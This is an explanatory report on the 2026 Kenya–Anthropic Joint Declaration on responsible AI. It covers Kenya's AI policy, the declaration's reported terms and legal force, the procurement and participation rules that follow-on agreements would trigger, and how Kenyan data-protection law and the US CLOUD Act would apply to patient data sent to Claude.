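# The Kenya–Anthropic partnership on responsible AI

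## Kenya, Anthropic and the talks before the declaration

Kenya and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, signed a Joint Declaration on responsible AI on 22 September 2026 in New York, alongside the UN General Assembly. Abraham Korir Sing'Oei, Kenya's Principal Secretary for Foreign Affairs, signed for the government and Elizabeth Kelly, Anthropic's Head of Beneficial Deployments, signed for the company, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, Anthropic sign framework for responsible AI cooperation* (2026). The declaration covers skills, research, public-sector uses, safety testing, education and health. It is a framework under which a ministry or agency can later make its own agreement with Anthropic for a specific programme.

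### Anthropic and the ways a government can use Claude

Anthropic describes itself in *Partnerships*, a running list of its deals and commitments, as an AI safety and research company. It also sells Claude, a family of large language models. These programs learn from very large amounts of text and can then answer questions, translate, summarise, write software and carry out longer tasks on a computer. The strongest versions of Claude are "frontier models", the field's term for the most capable general-purpose models of the moment.

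A government can adopt Claude in several ways, and what it gets depends on which it chooses. The simplest is a chat licence, where a ministry pays for staff accounts and officials type requests into an application much as private users would, for example to draft a letter or summarise a long report.

With a programming interface (usually called an "API"), an agency's own software sends text to Claude over the internet and receives an answer. The agency typically pays by the amount of text sent and received. A county health office could use the API to build a service that answers nurses' questions by text message, and the nurses might never see the name Claude. Such a service requires programmers and somebody to decide what it may answer.

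Claude Code, the company's coding tool, is for programmers. It reads, edits and tests existing software, so a government IT department could use it to repair or extend its own systems. Training may come with any of these or on its own.

Customers do not receive the model itself under any of these arrangements. Claude runs on computers owned by Anthropic or a cloud company. A ministry that stopped paying would lose access to Claude. It would keep what its staff had learned and any software they had written, but software built around Claude would need another model to work.

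The US government buys access in a similar way. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a procurement agreement with the General Services Administration, the federal purchasing agency, that gives government bodies a 40% discount on the API, Claude Enterprise and Claude for Government.

Kenya dealt with a different part of the company, the Beneficial Deployments team, which runs Anthropic's work in health, education and other public-benefit fields. The team's earlier agreement with Rwanda gives some idea of its methods. It worked with the Ministry of ICT and Innovation to design programmes around Rwanda's own priorities, according to AI Spectrum India's *Anthropic and the Government of Rwanda sign MOU for AI*, a repost of the company's announcement. Kelly described the investment as training, technical support and capacity building for teachers, health workers and public servants. Her signature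 on the Kenyan declaration places it on the same public-benefit side of the company but does not establish who will pay for what.

### Who makes AI policy in Kenya

At least five parts of the Kenyan state have a hand in AI policy, and the Joint Declaration came out of the diplomatic ones.

Ambassador Philip Thigo, Kenya's Special Envoy on Technology, witnessed the signing in New York. He has sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory board on AI since 2023 (Orwongo, 2026, *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules*). He also represented Kenya in San Francisco at the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which promotes collaboration on testing advanced models. Kenya was the only African member, according to KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco*. In December 2025, Kenya led the push for a UN Environment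 Assembly resolution that ties AI governance to environmental sustainability.

Orwongo explains this activity by arguing that smaller states carry more weight in multilateral forums than in bilateral arrangements with major powers. The Joint Declaration is a bilateral arrangement with a large company, so Kenya lacks the advantage of numbers it has at the UN.

The Ministry of Foreign and Diaspora Affairs signed the declaration for Kenya. The ministry and the Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary, which coordinates across ministries, will guide the cooperation. Capital FM adds only that the two will work with "relevant government institutions".

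One of the two offices guiding the Anthropic cooperation is presumably the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy (the ICT ministry), under Cabinet Secretary William Kabogo. It produced the national AI strategy and is now responsible for a national AI policy. Capital FM's *Govt Unveils AI Committee to Steer National Strategy* (2026) reports that the Cabinet created a Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence at the end of June 2026 to coordinate AI policy across government. It is unclear how the committee's coordinating job fits with that of the two offices.

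Diplomats negotiated the framework, but the officials who would use Claude work in hospitals, schools and line ministries. Every follow-on agreement requires those officials to want something specific and to have the staff to run it.

### The strategy, the draft policy and the stalled bill

The fullest statement of what Kenya wants from AI is the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025). Its stated vision is for the country to become Africa's leading hub for "model innovation", which means making AI models as well as using them. The plan rests on three pillars:

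- digital infrastructure, meaning affordable access to the computing and networks that AI needs;
- data, meaning a sustainable supply of it for AI and innovation;
- research and innovation, with localised models and their commercial use as the goal.

Four "enablers" support the pillars: governance, talent development, investment, and a culture of ethical and inclusive use. The strategy also commits the government to data sovereignty, a state's authority to decide which law governs how its public data is held and used. The misuses of AI it aims to guard against include disinformation campaigns and unauthorised surveillance.

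The areas in the Joint Declaration only partly match this plan. Both include research and skills, and safety testing fits loosely under governance. The plan's first pillar, computing infrastructure, is not among the reported areas of cooperation.

The International Science Council (2026) describes the strategy's aim as moving from consuming AI to exporting home-grown products. It lists the obstacles the strategy acknowledges: too few advanced experts, too little spending on local research, and gaps in data and regulation. An AI company can plausibly help with the shortage of experts, but it cannot write Kenya's regulations and would be an unsuitable choice to do so. Internet access is another limit. According to the strategy, Kenya had 22.71 million internet users in March 2024, or 40.8% of the population, so any service that depends on a web connection would have missed most Kenyans, although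 mobile connections outnumbered people.

Funding is another difficulty. The strategy needs 152 billion shillings (roughly $1.2 billion) over five years, according to The Standard's *Kenya bets Sh152 billion on AI to become Africa's technology hub*. But Kihaki reports in *AI budget gap raises election preparedness fears* that the government has no dedicated budget allocation for AI. Ordinary ministry budgets may cover some of the spending, though the lack of a dedicated allocation still makes outside partners more important. Kenya had such partners from the start. At the launch, Kabogo thanked the European Union, two German development bodies, a Canadian research funder and the British foreign office for their support, according to the Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy's *Kenya's Artificial Intelligence (AI) Strategy 2025-2030 launched at the KICC, Nairobi*.

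Inside Privacy, a blog by lawyers at the firm Covington, notes that the strategy is not legally binding by itself and that companies should watch for the rules that follow it. Kenya has since tried to make such rules in two ways, but neither has produced any yet.

The first route is a national policy, which the strategy lists as an early milestone. In July 2026 the ICT ministry published a draft Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Technologies Policy for public comment until 4 August. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the ministry's stated aims include innovation, stronger infrastructure and skills, and the country's "strategic autonomy".

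The second is Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, which was published on 19 February 2026 and had its first reading in the Senate on 2 April. Its purpose, according to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026), is to "regulate and govern artificial intelligence", and it would create an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. According to Ngugi (2026), in *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*, the Commissioner could register and audit AI systems, investigate complaints and enforce the rules. A separate AI Authority would set standards and run "sandboxes", where start-ups test products under supervision, and an advisory committee would keep the government informed about new risks. Penalties would include fines of up to 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or a percentage of annual turnover, and prison terms of up to two years for offences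 such as harmful deepfakes.

The Senate's ICT committee rejected the bill in October because its members thought that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant compliance work would drive local developers out of a young market. Ngugi finds the worry reasonable, since most Kenyan AI firms are small start-ups that adapt open-source tools and have no legal departments, but he adds that rejecting the bill does not solve the original problem. By 4 December the committee was recommending that the Senate not proceed with the bill and that legislation wait for a national policy, according to Whitehead's *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (2026). The tracker in Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), which a parliamentary monitoring group maintains, lists the bill at second reading with no recorded Senate vote.

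Kenya had no dedicated AI law when it signed with Anthropic. The Data Protection Act of 2019 gives some protection, including on automated decisions. Under Nyamu's bill, a ministry using a Claude-based service might also have had to list it on a public register and have it audited by an office outside the ministry. Without such an office, the people who write each follow-on agreement are responsible for more of the checking.

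### The July 2026 meeting in Silicon Valley

The first publicly documented talks took place in July 2026, when Thigo met Anthropic's leadership in Silicon Valley, including Kelly and the chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* (Lusige, 2026) relies largely on Thigo's own description of the meeting, including a post he wrote afterwards, so it gives Kenya's version of the conversation.

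The two sides identified five priorities:

- health care;
- education and "learner pathways", which Lusige does not define but which usually means the routes that take a student from school into further study or work;
- AI skills for public servants;
- "executive AI fluency and foresight", apparently a matter of teaching senior decision-makers enough about AI to plan for it;
- research that starts from African priorities and real uses.

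Thigo argued for a new model of partnership with frontier AI companies. He wanted the two sides to rely on "co creation" and trust, design for safety from the start, develop skills inside Kenya and share the aim of improving people's lives. The participants agreed that a partnership should begin by understanding the local setting and involving the institutions and innovators already working there, and that the partners should define a problem before anyone deploys technology to solve it. They also discussed extending the model to other African countries.

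The argument is reasonable. A company that arrives with a finished product will tend to look for problems the product fits, and a ministry with few AI specialists will find it hard to object. If the ministry has to state the problem first, it at least has a standard for judging the result. But co-creation takes capable people on both sides, and Kenya's own strategy lists a shortage of experts among the country's gaps. A ministry that cannot yet specify what it needs may approve the company's suggestion and call it joint work.

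*Kenya Meets US Embassy and AmCham Delegation on AI Cooperation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that officials in Nairobi had also met a delegation from the US embassy and the American Chamber of Commerce earlier in July to discuss cooperation on AI. The ICT ministry was consulting on the draft policy at the time, so Thigo was discussing priorities with a supplier before the government had settled its own policy.

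The list of subjects changed slightly between July and September. Health, education, research and skills carried over. The July priorities included training public servants, while the declaration also covers public-sector applications, a larger undertaking because it puts Claude into the work of government. Safety, a general principle in July, became a separate area of cooperation called safety and evaluation. Thigo had been pressing that subject elsewhere. Five days before the signing, Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026) reported his remark that talks on AI safety had gained momentum since President William Ruto and President Emmanuel Macron of France held a session on it in Nairobi. There is no record of whether that work shaped the declaration. Executive fluency is missing from the reported September list, though it could easily fit under skills.

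### What each side stands to gain

Anthropic's stated reasoning for this kind of work comes from Rwanda, where Kelly said that "technology is only as valuable as its reach" and spoke of people using AI safely and independently. Wider reach could also bring Anthropic future customers, and a company that sells discounted access to the US government has an interest in other governments. That is an inference from its business, and Anthropic has not declared such a motive for Kenya.

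Munga (2026) argues in *A Kenya Technology Prosperity Deal Could Help Washington Secure Durable AI Partnerships* that the US government needs strategic relationships with emerging markets in Africa to carry out its global AI agenda, and should begin with Kenya. Her argument concerns American foreign policy and is not evidence that Anthropic acted on the US government's behalf.

Kenya's hopes are easier to document because Thigo has stated them several times. In January he described Kenya as "moving from being merely a user to a creator of technology". At the signing he spoke of local expertise, technology suited to Kenyan needs, stronger institutions and inclusive growth. *Kenya Signs AI Cooperation Deal with Anthropic* (Bwire, 2026) cites officials familiar with the partnership as saying that Kenyan institutions are to help develop the projects, and that the aim is to build local technical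 capacity before expanding the applications that succeed.

How far this can move Kenya from using AI to creating it depends on what counts as creating. With an API and trained programmers, Kenyans can build and own a maternal-health service or a tutoring program, and perhaps sell it abroad, but the underlying model would still be Anthropic's. The strategy's larger goal is for Kenya to lead in making models, which would require computing power, data and research money that access to Claude does not provide.

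## What the Joint Declaration says and what it binds

Neither Kenya nor Anthropic appears to have published the full text of the Joint Declaration, and no foreign ministry release or company statement about it has surfaced. Its terms are known publicly from press reports, mainly Capital FM's, which paraphrase the document. This makes it hard to tell how binding a clause is, because that can depend on one verb. For example, a clause saying Anthropic "shall train" officials would be a promise, while one saying the two sides "intend to explore" training would commit them to very little.

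### The signing

Korir Sing'Oei and Elizabeth Kelly signed the Joint Declaration on 22 September 2026. Philip Thigo was the witness for Kenya, and Courtney O'Donnell, Anthropic's Global Impact Lead, was the witness for Anthropic. O'Donnell's title of ambassador comes from an earlier post representing the United States at UNESCO. Witnesses confirm that a signing took place and take on no duties by doing so.

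Signing during the UN General Assembly adds no legal weight either. Governments sign many side agreements then because so many senior officials are in New York that week, and the UN is not a party to them. The timing was also awkward, because the signing came days after an Anthropic threat report that described covert political posting in Kenya using Claude (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*).

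### The areas of cooperation

The reported text mostly names subjects, while the officials' remarks mostly describe hoped-for results.

The first area on the list is AI skills and capacity building. Capital FM adds that the framework recognises a need to strengthen African capacity to help develop, evaluate and govern advanced AI. "African" is wider than Kenya, and fits the July talks about extending the model to other countries. Thigo described the aim more narrowly, saying the partnership would help Kenya "build local AI expertise". Nyambura's headline, *Kenya signs AI deal with Claude to boost public-sector skills*, narrows it further to people who work for the state. The reports don't make clear whether the declaration covers teaching civil servants to draft letters with a chatbot or teaching engineers to test frontier models, which would require very different courses.

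The reports give the least detail on research. Capital FM only lists it, and Bwire adds only that the partnership is to strengthen research capacity. In July the two sides had discussed research that starts from African priorities, but it is unclear whether that idea is in the signed text. The reports do not identify a university, a research question or a source of funds. They also do not say whether Kenyan researchers would get special access to Anthropic's models or the same access as any paying customer, which would greatly affect what they could study.

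The third area is "responsible public-sector applications". According to Bwire, Kenyan institutions and Anthropic will jointly develop and test AI applications in projects that fit Kenya's priorities and legal framework. Officials have not said which ministry would go first. Kenya has no AI law, which would normally define "responsible". The reported text partly fills this gap by making any use of government data subject to Kenyan data-protection, cybersecurity and public-sector rules. Those rules cover how an agency handles information, but they do much less to ensure that a chatbot gives citizens correct advice.

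Safety and evaluation could mean testing AI models themselves or testing services built on them. An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how often it errs and whether it behaves safely. Bwire describes the work as assessing "the safety and performance of advanced AI systems", which suggests tests of the models. But a ministry could also evaluate one service built on Claude, for instance by checking a sample of its answers in Swahili against those of a trained official. Testing a model requires specialists and deep access to it, while a good county office could test a service with a few weeks' preparation. It is unclear from Thigo's remarks at the signing which kind of testing is meant.

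The last area is education and health, where the declaration covers "locally relevant" uses of AI. Bwire uses the verb "explore" here, which is weaker than the "develop and test" he uses for applications in general. This wording is not a commitment to put Claude into schools or clinics.

### From the declaration to a working programme

Under what Capital FM calls an umbrella framework, turning the declaration into a service that people use would probably take six steps. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others.

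1. **The declaration sets the areas and principles.** This is reported, and it is the only step known to have happened.
2. **A ministry or agency proposes a programme.** Capital FM reports that public bodies can develop programmes. That they would begin with a written proposal is an inference, and Anthropic might just as easily approach a ministry with an idea.
3. **Two offices coordinate.** Capital FM reports this role for the Office of the Prime Cabinet Secretary and the foreign ministry. Whether they can block a proposal, or only need to hear about it, is unknown.
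4. **The ministry and Anthropic sign a follow-on agreement.** Capital FM mentions "specific programmes and partnerships" but no particular form of document. A separate agreement is a safe inference, since somebody has to settle the price, the handling of data and the responsibility for errors.
5. **The ministry runs a pilot.** This is an inference: the officials Bwire cites want to expand the applications that succeed, and nobody can know which ones succeed without trying them first.
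6. **The programme expands.** The same unnamed officials describe expansion as an aim. There is no report of who would judge a pilot successful, or by what measure.

The framework leaves much to the later steps. Suppose the Ministry of Health finds that clinics send patients to hospital with incomplete referral letters, and it wants a tool that drafts them from a nurse's notes. Under the declaration, the ministry could open talks with Anthropic and would know which offices to inform. Everything else would still need to be decided, including whether patients' names leave the clinic, how many wrong letters in a thousand are tolerable, who answers for a wrong one, and who pays once the pilot ends. The ministry would also need to compare the tool with an alternative, perhaps a better paper form, because a form costs almost nothing and might fix most of the problem.

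Kenya's constitution gives most health services to the 47 county governments and leaves policy and the national referral hospitals to the national health ministry. Capital FM's description of the umbrella mentions ministries, departments and agencies, which are national bodies. A county could presumably make its own arrangement with Anthropic, but a national pilot in county clinics would need the counties' consent and some of their staff time.

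There is a good argument for an umbrella declaration of this kind. Health and education officials know their own problems, and a single national contract signed by diplomats would have forced them to accept somebody else's guess. Separate agreements also let one programme fail without ending the others. However, each ministry negotiates alone with the same experienced company, and later ministries may repeat earlier mistakes unless the coordinating offices collect what each one learns. A standard set of clauses on data, testing and exit would help a good deal, and the coordinating offices could write one before any ministry signs.

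### Legal force

The press has called the document a "declaration", an "agreement", a "deal" and a "framework", but the label does not decide whether it is binding. Under the common law Kenya inherited from Britain, a contract requires, among other things, that the parties intend to be legally bound and that the terms are definite enough for a court to enforce. A general undertaking to cooperate on research would probably be too vague to meet the second requirement. The reported terms contain no sum, quantity or deadline that a court could enforce.

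A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is the document most similar to a joint declaration. It is a written statement of intended cooperation, usually not enforceable in court. It tends to be more practical than a declaration, often setting out who will do what, for how long, and how either side can leave. The US government uses MOUs for its Technology Prosperity Deals, which the Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes as non-binding agreements between the White House science office and allied countries. Britain, Japan, South Korea and Sweden had signed such deals by mid-2026. These deals cover important matters such as technology standards and AI exports, so a non-binding form does not mean that the signatories consider the subject minor.

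The Joint Declaration is not a treaty, though it looks somewhat like one because the foreign ministry signed it at a UN gathering while two people with the title of ambassador watched. International law reserves treaties for states and international organisations, so Anthropic could not be a party to one. Kenya's Treaty Making and Ratification Act of 2012 requires the National Assembly to approve a treaty before the government ratifies it, and under the constitution a ratified treaty becomes part of Kenyan law. The declaration does not have a treaty's force, and the government did not need Parliament's approval to sign it.

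The reported terms of the declaration include none of the obligations of a procurement contract, which would set out what Anthropic must deliver and what Kenya must pay, and would let either sue if the other failed. It therefore seems that Anthropic doesn't have to offer Kenya anything further and Kenya doesn't have to buy anything. Otherwise non-binding documents sometimes contain a few binding clauses, typically on confidentiality or the law that governs disputes, and only the full text could show whether this one does.

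The Declaration's weak legal form suits Kenya in some ways. AI models change within months, and a ministry that committed itself in September 2026 to a fixed product for five years would probably regret it. But a non-binding document can still shape what a government does. When Kenya and the United States issued a non-binding joint statement on AI and data in 2024, Public Citizen's *U.S.-Kenya Digital Policy Cooperation Must Protect Policy Space to Regulate Big Tech* argued that such cooperation had to raise consumer protections rather than lower them. The US advocacy group worried that friendly language about data flows could later make regulation harder.

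The same worry applies here, though less strongly. The Joint Declaration leaves Parliament as free to pass an AI law as before, and the reported text defers to Kenyan law on data. Its influence is more likely to be practical, because a ministry that wants an AI tool now has one supplier with a signed framework, a known contact and the foreign ministry's approval, while a rival has to introduce itself first.

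### Kenyan rules that a follow-on agreement could trigger

The main legal checks would apply to the follow-on agreements. Article 227 of the constitution requires public bodies to buy goods and services through a system that is fair, equitable, transparent, competitive and cost-effective. The Public Procurement and Asset Disposal Act of 2015 sets out the procedures. The default is an open tender, in which the agency publishes what it needs and any qualified supplier can bid. In an open tender for a tutoring service, a ministry would describe the service and let suppliers of other models compete with Anthropic.

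Two of the Act's exceptions matter for Claude. An agency may buy directly from one supplier in limited cases, including when it already uses that supplier's technology and needs compatible additions. A small pilot could therefore make a later purchase without competition easier to justify. The Act also exempts some purchases under bilateral agreements between Kenya and a foreign government, agency or "entity". A ministry in a hurry might argue that an American company is a foreign entity and the Joint Declaration is a bilateral agreement, but that reading seems strained because the exemption appears to be aimed at dealings with other governments and public lenders.

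Free access is harder to classify under the Act. If Anthropic gave a ministry a year of Claude at no charge, bidders would have no price to beat, and officials might treat the arrangement as a gift. But the Act defines procurement broadly enough to include licences, so officials would be wise to take advice first. They would also do well to ask what the service will cost in the second year.

Public participation is a separate duty. Article 10 of the constitution lists it among the national values that bind state bodies when they make or carry out policy, and Kenyan courts have enforced it. In 2014 the High Court struck down Kiambu County's finance law because the county had not involved the public properly. That case concerned legislation, and a ministry probably would not have to hold hearings before buying thirty chat accounts. The duty is much more likely to apply to a system that marks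 national examinations or helps decide who receives a cash benefit. It is unclear whether it applies to cases in between, and a cautious ministry would consult early because a court can undo a programme after the money has been spent.

The Access to Information Act of 2016 may be the most useful of these rules to an outsider. Citizens can request documents that public bodies hold, and the Joint Declaration is an obvious choice. The Act also requires public bodies to publish the main details of contracts they sign, including the service, the sum, the supplier and the period. One of its exemptions covers commercial interests, and a supplier could invoke it to keep its prices confidential.

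### Terms that neither side has disclosed

No report of the declaration mentions a sum of money, a number of licences, a duration, a numerical target or an exclusivity clause. An umbrella framework would leave some of these for later. The number of Claude accounts for teachers, for instance, depends on a programme that nobody has designed yet. But a duration or an exclusivity clause would belong in the framework itself, so if either exists, it is probably already in the signed text.

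Other frameworks show that a loose document can still include a number or a date. A day before the New York signing, Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Five-Year AI and Data Pact With Stanford's Hoover Institution*, reported a five-year agreement with a working group at the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, to apply data and AI to policy. Its first project is monitoring El Niño. When Kenya's Ministry of ICT announced a Letter of Strategic Intent with India and Italy, it disclosed a goal of 100 "AI Diffusion Pathways" by 2030. It is unclear what counts as a pathway, but the goal at least gives a number to check in 2030. Rwanda's MOU with Anthropic came with public statements from both sides and, as The New Times reported, has a term of three years.

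Anthropic publishes figures for some of its own commitments too. Its list of partnerships includes an October 2026 pledge of $150 million over three years to the Genesis Mission, a US federal science programme. Four days before the Kenyan signing, Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each said they expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation of AI. Anthropic may have budgeted money for Kenya, but its willingness to announce large sums elsewhere is a reason not to assume that there is a large sum behind the declaration.

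An exclusive partnership looks unlikely. Lusige described the July talks as part of a wider effort to form partnerships with leading AI companies, and an exclusive deal with one of them would have defeated that purpose. A ministry could still end up using only one supplier without an exclusivity clause.

The lack of a published text also fits a pattern in Kenya's dealings with technology companies. *Inside Kenya's Hidden Deals with Big Tech* (Atieno, Chukunzira and Saba, 2026), an investigation published six days after the signing for the African newspaper The Continent, counted at least 12 publicly documented engagements since 2023, including Microsoft's role in agriculture and Amazon's expansion into public infrastructure. The agreements, negotiations and oversight behind many of them remained largely hidden. This weakens the assumption that details of the Anthropic declaration will eventually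 come out, though it does not prove that the declaration contains anything embarrassing. Since the declaration reportedly sets no prices, commercial secrecy is a poor reason for withholding it. Publishing it would settle most of the uncertainties about duration, exclusivity and binding clauses.

### After September

Neither side appears to have announced a follow-on agreement, pilot or expansion between October and early December 2026. Some accounts date an expansion to October, but no announcement from that month supports them. The government partnership Anthropic expanded that month was with the US General Services Administration.

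Anthropic's own pages don't mention Kenya for the dates that matter most. On 11 November, its partnerships list went from the Accenture entry of 18 September to the Genesis Mission entry of 8 October, with no entry for the signing in New York. The latest entries in its *Announcements*, dated from late October to 10 November, are about its share offering, new models and scientific partners. A ministry could have begun work without telling the press, and Anthropic may not list every arrangement. Ten weeks is also a short time for a government to identify a problem, find staff and money, and clear a purchase. But on the public record, the partnership had not moved past the first of its six steps by early December.

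## Whose law governs the data

A follow-on agreement could put patient files, school records or tax queries through Claude. The reported terms of the Joint Declaration are more specific about data than about anything else. According to Capital FM, Kenyan law will govern how data is accessed, processed and used under future programmes. The cooperation does not reduce Kenya's authority over its public data, and state bodies must still protect personal and sensitive information.

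These clauses mostly restate existing law. The foreign ministry has no power to exempt a hospital from an Act of Parliament, so Kenyan data law would have applied to the hospital even without the clauses. They could still help Kenya in a negotiation. If Anthropic's lawyers proposed Californian law for a contract with the Ministry of Health, the ministry could point to a document in which the company had accepted Kenyan law. But the reported clauses don't specify where the data would be stored, which court would hear a dispute or how Kenya would check what happened to its records.

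### What Kenyan law requires

The main statute is the Data Protection Act, in force since November 2019. Kenya Law's *Data Protection Act* (2019), the official text, defines personal data as any information about a person who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A "data controller" decides why and how to use such data, and a "data processor" handles it on the controller's behalf. Both must obey the Act, even from abroad, if they process data about people in Kenya. Anthropic would therefore fall under it even without an office in Nairobi.

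Every use of personal data needs a lawful basis. Consent is one, but a public body can often rely on a legal obligation or on a task it carries out in the public interest. For example, a county can bill a property owner without asking permission. It may collect only the data the purpose requires, and keep it in identifiable form only as long as the purpose lasts.

Kenyan law sets stricter rules for sensitive data, which it defines broadly. The definition covers health, ethnicity, belief, biometric data such as fingerprints, property details, and the names of a person's parents, children and spouse. An ordinary school admission form therefore contains a lot of sensitive data. For health data, a health-care provider or someone with a duty of professional secrecy must take responsibility for the processing.

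A controller, such as a ministry launching a clinic tool, must write an impact assessment for any project likely to put people's rights at high risk. The assessment describes the processing, why it is necessary, its risks and the measures against them. The controller must submit it to the Data Commissioner, who heads the regulator, sixty days before processing begins.

People also have a right not to be subject to a decision that a machine makes alone, if the decision has legal effects or affects them significantly. This right has exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises. Suppose a ministry uses Claude to rank applications for school bursaries. If the software rejects everyone below a certain rank, the right plainly applies. If an official reads each application and Claude's summary before deciding, it probably does not. It is harder to say whether the right applies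 if an official approves 300 recommendations in an afternoon, with little time to consider each one.

The Commissioner serves a single six-year term and must by law act independently. The office can open an investigation without a complaint, summon witnesses, demand information, carry out inspections and audit the systems of controllers and processors. The maximum administrative fine is 5 million shillings (about $39,000) or 1% of the previous year's turnover, whichever is lower, a small sum for a large AI company. An enforcement notice that made a ministry stop using a service would probably matter more to both sides.

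The Computer Misuse and Cybercrimes Act of 2018 makes unauthorised access to a computer system a crime and lets the state designate critical information infrastructure, whose owners then face audits. A Claude service connected to a national hospital system could be subject to those audits, while a few chat accounts probably would not. Public bodies that use cloud services must also follow the ICT Authority's 2019 standards, according to AWS's *Guidance on understanding the Data Protection Act, 2019 requirements*. The Digital Health Act of 2023 treats health data as a strategic national asset and requires safeguards when anyone shares it, as Maleche, Sekalala and Wafula (2025) explain in *Health Data Protection and Governance under the Kenya–US Health Agreement*.

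### A patient's note sent abroad

Suppose a nurse at a county clinic writes a note about a 34-year-old woman with tuberculosis and HIV. A program built on Claude's API sends the note to a server abroad, which returns a referral letter a few seconds later.

The clinic, or the county that runs it, is the controller because it chose the tool and the purpose. If the national health ministry made those choices, it would probably share the role, since the Act allows joint controllers. Anthropic would be a processor, as would a Kenyan firm that ran the program and perhaps a cloud company that hosted Claude. The Act requires a written contract that limits a processor to the controller's instructions. A processor that goes beyond those instructions counts as a controller for the processing they didn't cover.

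The clinic has a good lawful basis for writing the note, because it cannot treat the patient properly without one, but it needs a separate ground for sending the note abroad. Under section 48, as reproduced by ICT Policy Africa (2019), a controller can transfer data after showing the Commissioner that suitable safeguards exist, and comparable laws in the destination country help to show this. The United States lacks a strong federal data-protection system, as Public Citizen pointed out in 2024, so the clinic would have to rely on the contract for most of its safeguards. Health data also needs the patient's explicit consent before it can leave Kenya, according to a commentary on the US health deal in The Standard.

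Relying on consent is difficult in a clinic because the Act requires it to be free, specific and informed. A sick woman who thinks she won't get a referral if she refuses is not choosing freely, so the clinic would need to offer her a handwritten referral letter as a real alternative.

The regulations under the Act may block the transfer anyway. *The Data Protection General Regulations 2021* (Office of the Data Protection Commissioner, 2021) require processing for certain purposes of strategic interest to the state, including primary and secondary health care and basic education, to go through a server in Kenya, with at least one working copy of the data stored there. On a strict reading, the clinic could not send the note abroad at all, though a looser reading would let Claude process a temporary copy while the main record stayed in Kenya. A health ministry would want the Commissioner's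 written view before spending anything on a pilot.

The Act sets no fixed retention period. The clinic may need the medical record for years, but Anthropic needs its copy only until it has returned the letter. In 2025 Anthropic normally deleted API inputs and outputs within 30 days, but kept content flagged for breaking its usage rules for longer. It also offered some business customers "zero retention", under which it generally did not store their text after answering. A clinic should ask for this, since it gains nothing from Anthropic keeping a copy.

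Anthropic's commercial terms of 2025 also barred it from training models on business customers' content. Its consumer terms allowed it to train on the chats of users who had left the training setting on, and to keep those chats for up to five years. A nurse who pasted the same note into a personal Claude account because the clinic's tool was down could have sent it under these weaker terms. Anthropic can revise its standard terms, so a follow-on agreement should specify its own rules on retention and training.

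If the note leaked, the patient could complain to the Commissioner, orally or electronically, under the complaint regulations that CYRILLA reproduces. The Act also gives her a right to compensation, including for distress. The county would be the easiest party to claim against, because she can find it and it has assets in Kenya. Anthropic would owe her money only if it had broken a processor's own duties or ignored the controller's instructions, and she would struggle to prove either from a log in another country. She would also have to learn of the leak. A processor has 48 hours to report a breach to the controller, which then has duties to inform the Commissioner and the patient, but these rules help only if somebody notices the breach.

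### Kenyan law and American servers

Kenyan law would still apply to the data abroad, but Anthropic would also have to obey US law. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, US authorities with a valid warrant or order can require an American technology provider to hand over data it controls, wherever the data is stored. A Kenyan ban on disclosure would give Anthropic grounds to object, but it would not cancel the order. If the objection failed, Anthropic would probably obey the US court, because most of its staff and money are in the United States.

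A US court can also override a promise to delete. In 2025, during the New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a judge ordered OpenAI to keep user conversations that it would normally have deleted. The order did not affect business customers with zero-retention arrangements, which is another reason for a clinic to want such an arrangement. American prosecutors are unlikely to be interested in a tuberculosis referral from Kisumu, but they might want records of politicians, security officials or Americans living in Kenya.

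When Anthropic signed its deal with Rwanda, the Georgetown law professor Anupam Chander welcomed the access to AI but warned Rwanda to make sure the company did not misuse its data. Kenya has some experience enforcing its law against US technology companies. Devex, which reported Chander's remarks, recalled Kenya's 2023 dispute with World, formerly Worldcoin, which scanned people's eyes and paid them in cryptocurrency. In 2025 the High Court ordered the deletion of the biometric data World had collected in Kenya. Enforcement could be harder against an API supplier, which may have nobody in the country, whereas World had sent people to scan eyes in Nairobi.

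Local hosting is the most obvious response. According to Inside Privacy, Kenya's AI strategy may signal pressure on foreign companies to keep data in the country. Technology firms have launched Kenya's first "sovereign cloud", a service meant to spare governments and businesses from sending sensitive data to distant servers, according to Njaaga's *Tech firms launch country first sovereign cloud to protect sensitive data*. Such a cloud could hold the clinic's main records and satisfy the rule about a working copy in Kenya. But the note still has to reach Claude, which would run in that cloud only if Anthropic agreed to install it. Even then the CLOUD Act would apply, because it depends on who controls the data, not where it is stored. American law would also apply to the cloud's owner if it had an American parent company.

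European servers are another option, and cloud companies already offer Claude from some, though Anthropic would still be an American company. *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks* (Whitehead, 2026) reported in November that the two had finished talks on "adequacy", the EU's test of whether another country protects personal data well enough to receive it freely from Europe. The test covers data sent to Kenya, so it would not authorise the clinic's transfer, but similar laws on both sides would help the clinic argue that safeguards exist.

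The clinic could also remove identifiers before sending the note. Its software would replace the woman's name with a code, delete her phone number and village, and restore them all when the letter came back. This is easy to do and removes much of the risk. The Act calls it pseudonymisation, and because the clinic can reverse it, the note arguably remains personal data. The rest of the text may also identify her, since few 34-year-old women in one district have both diseases and also have twins born in August. Deleting those facts would protect her better but might make the referral letter worse.

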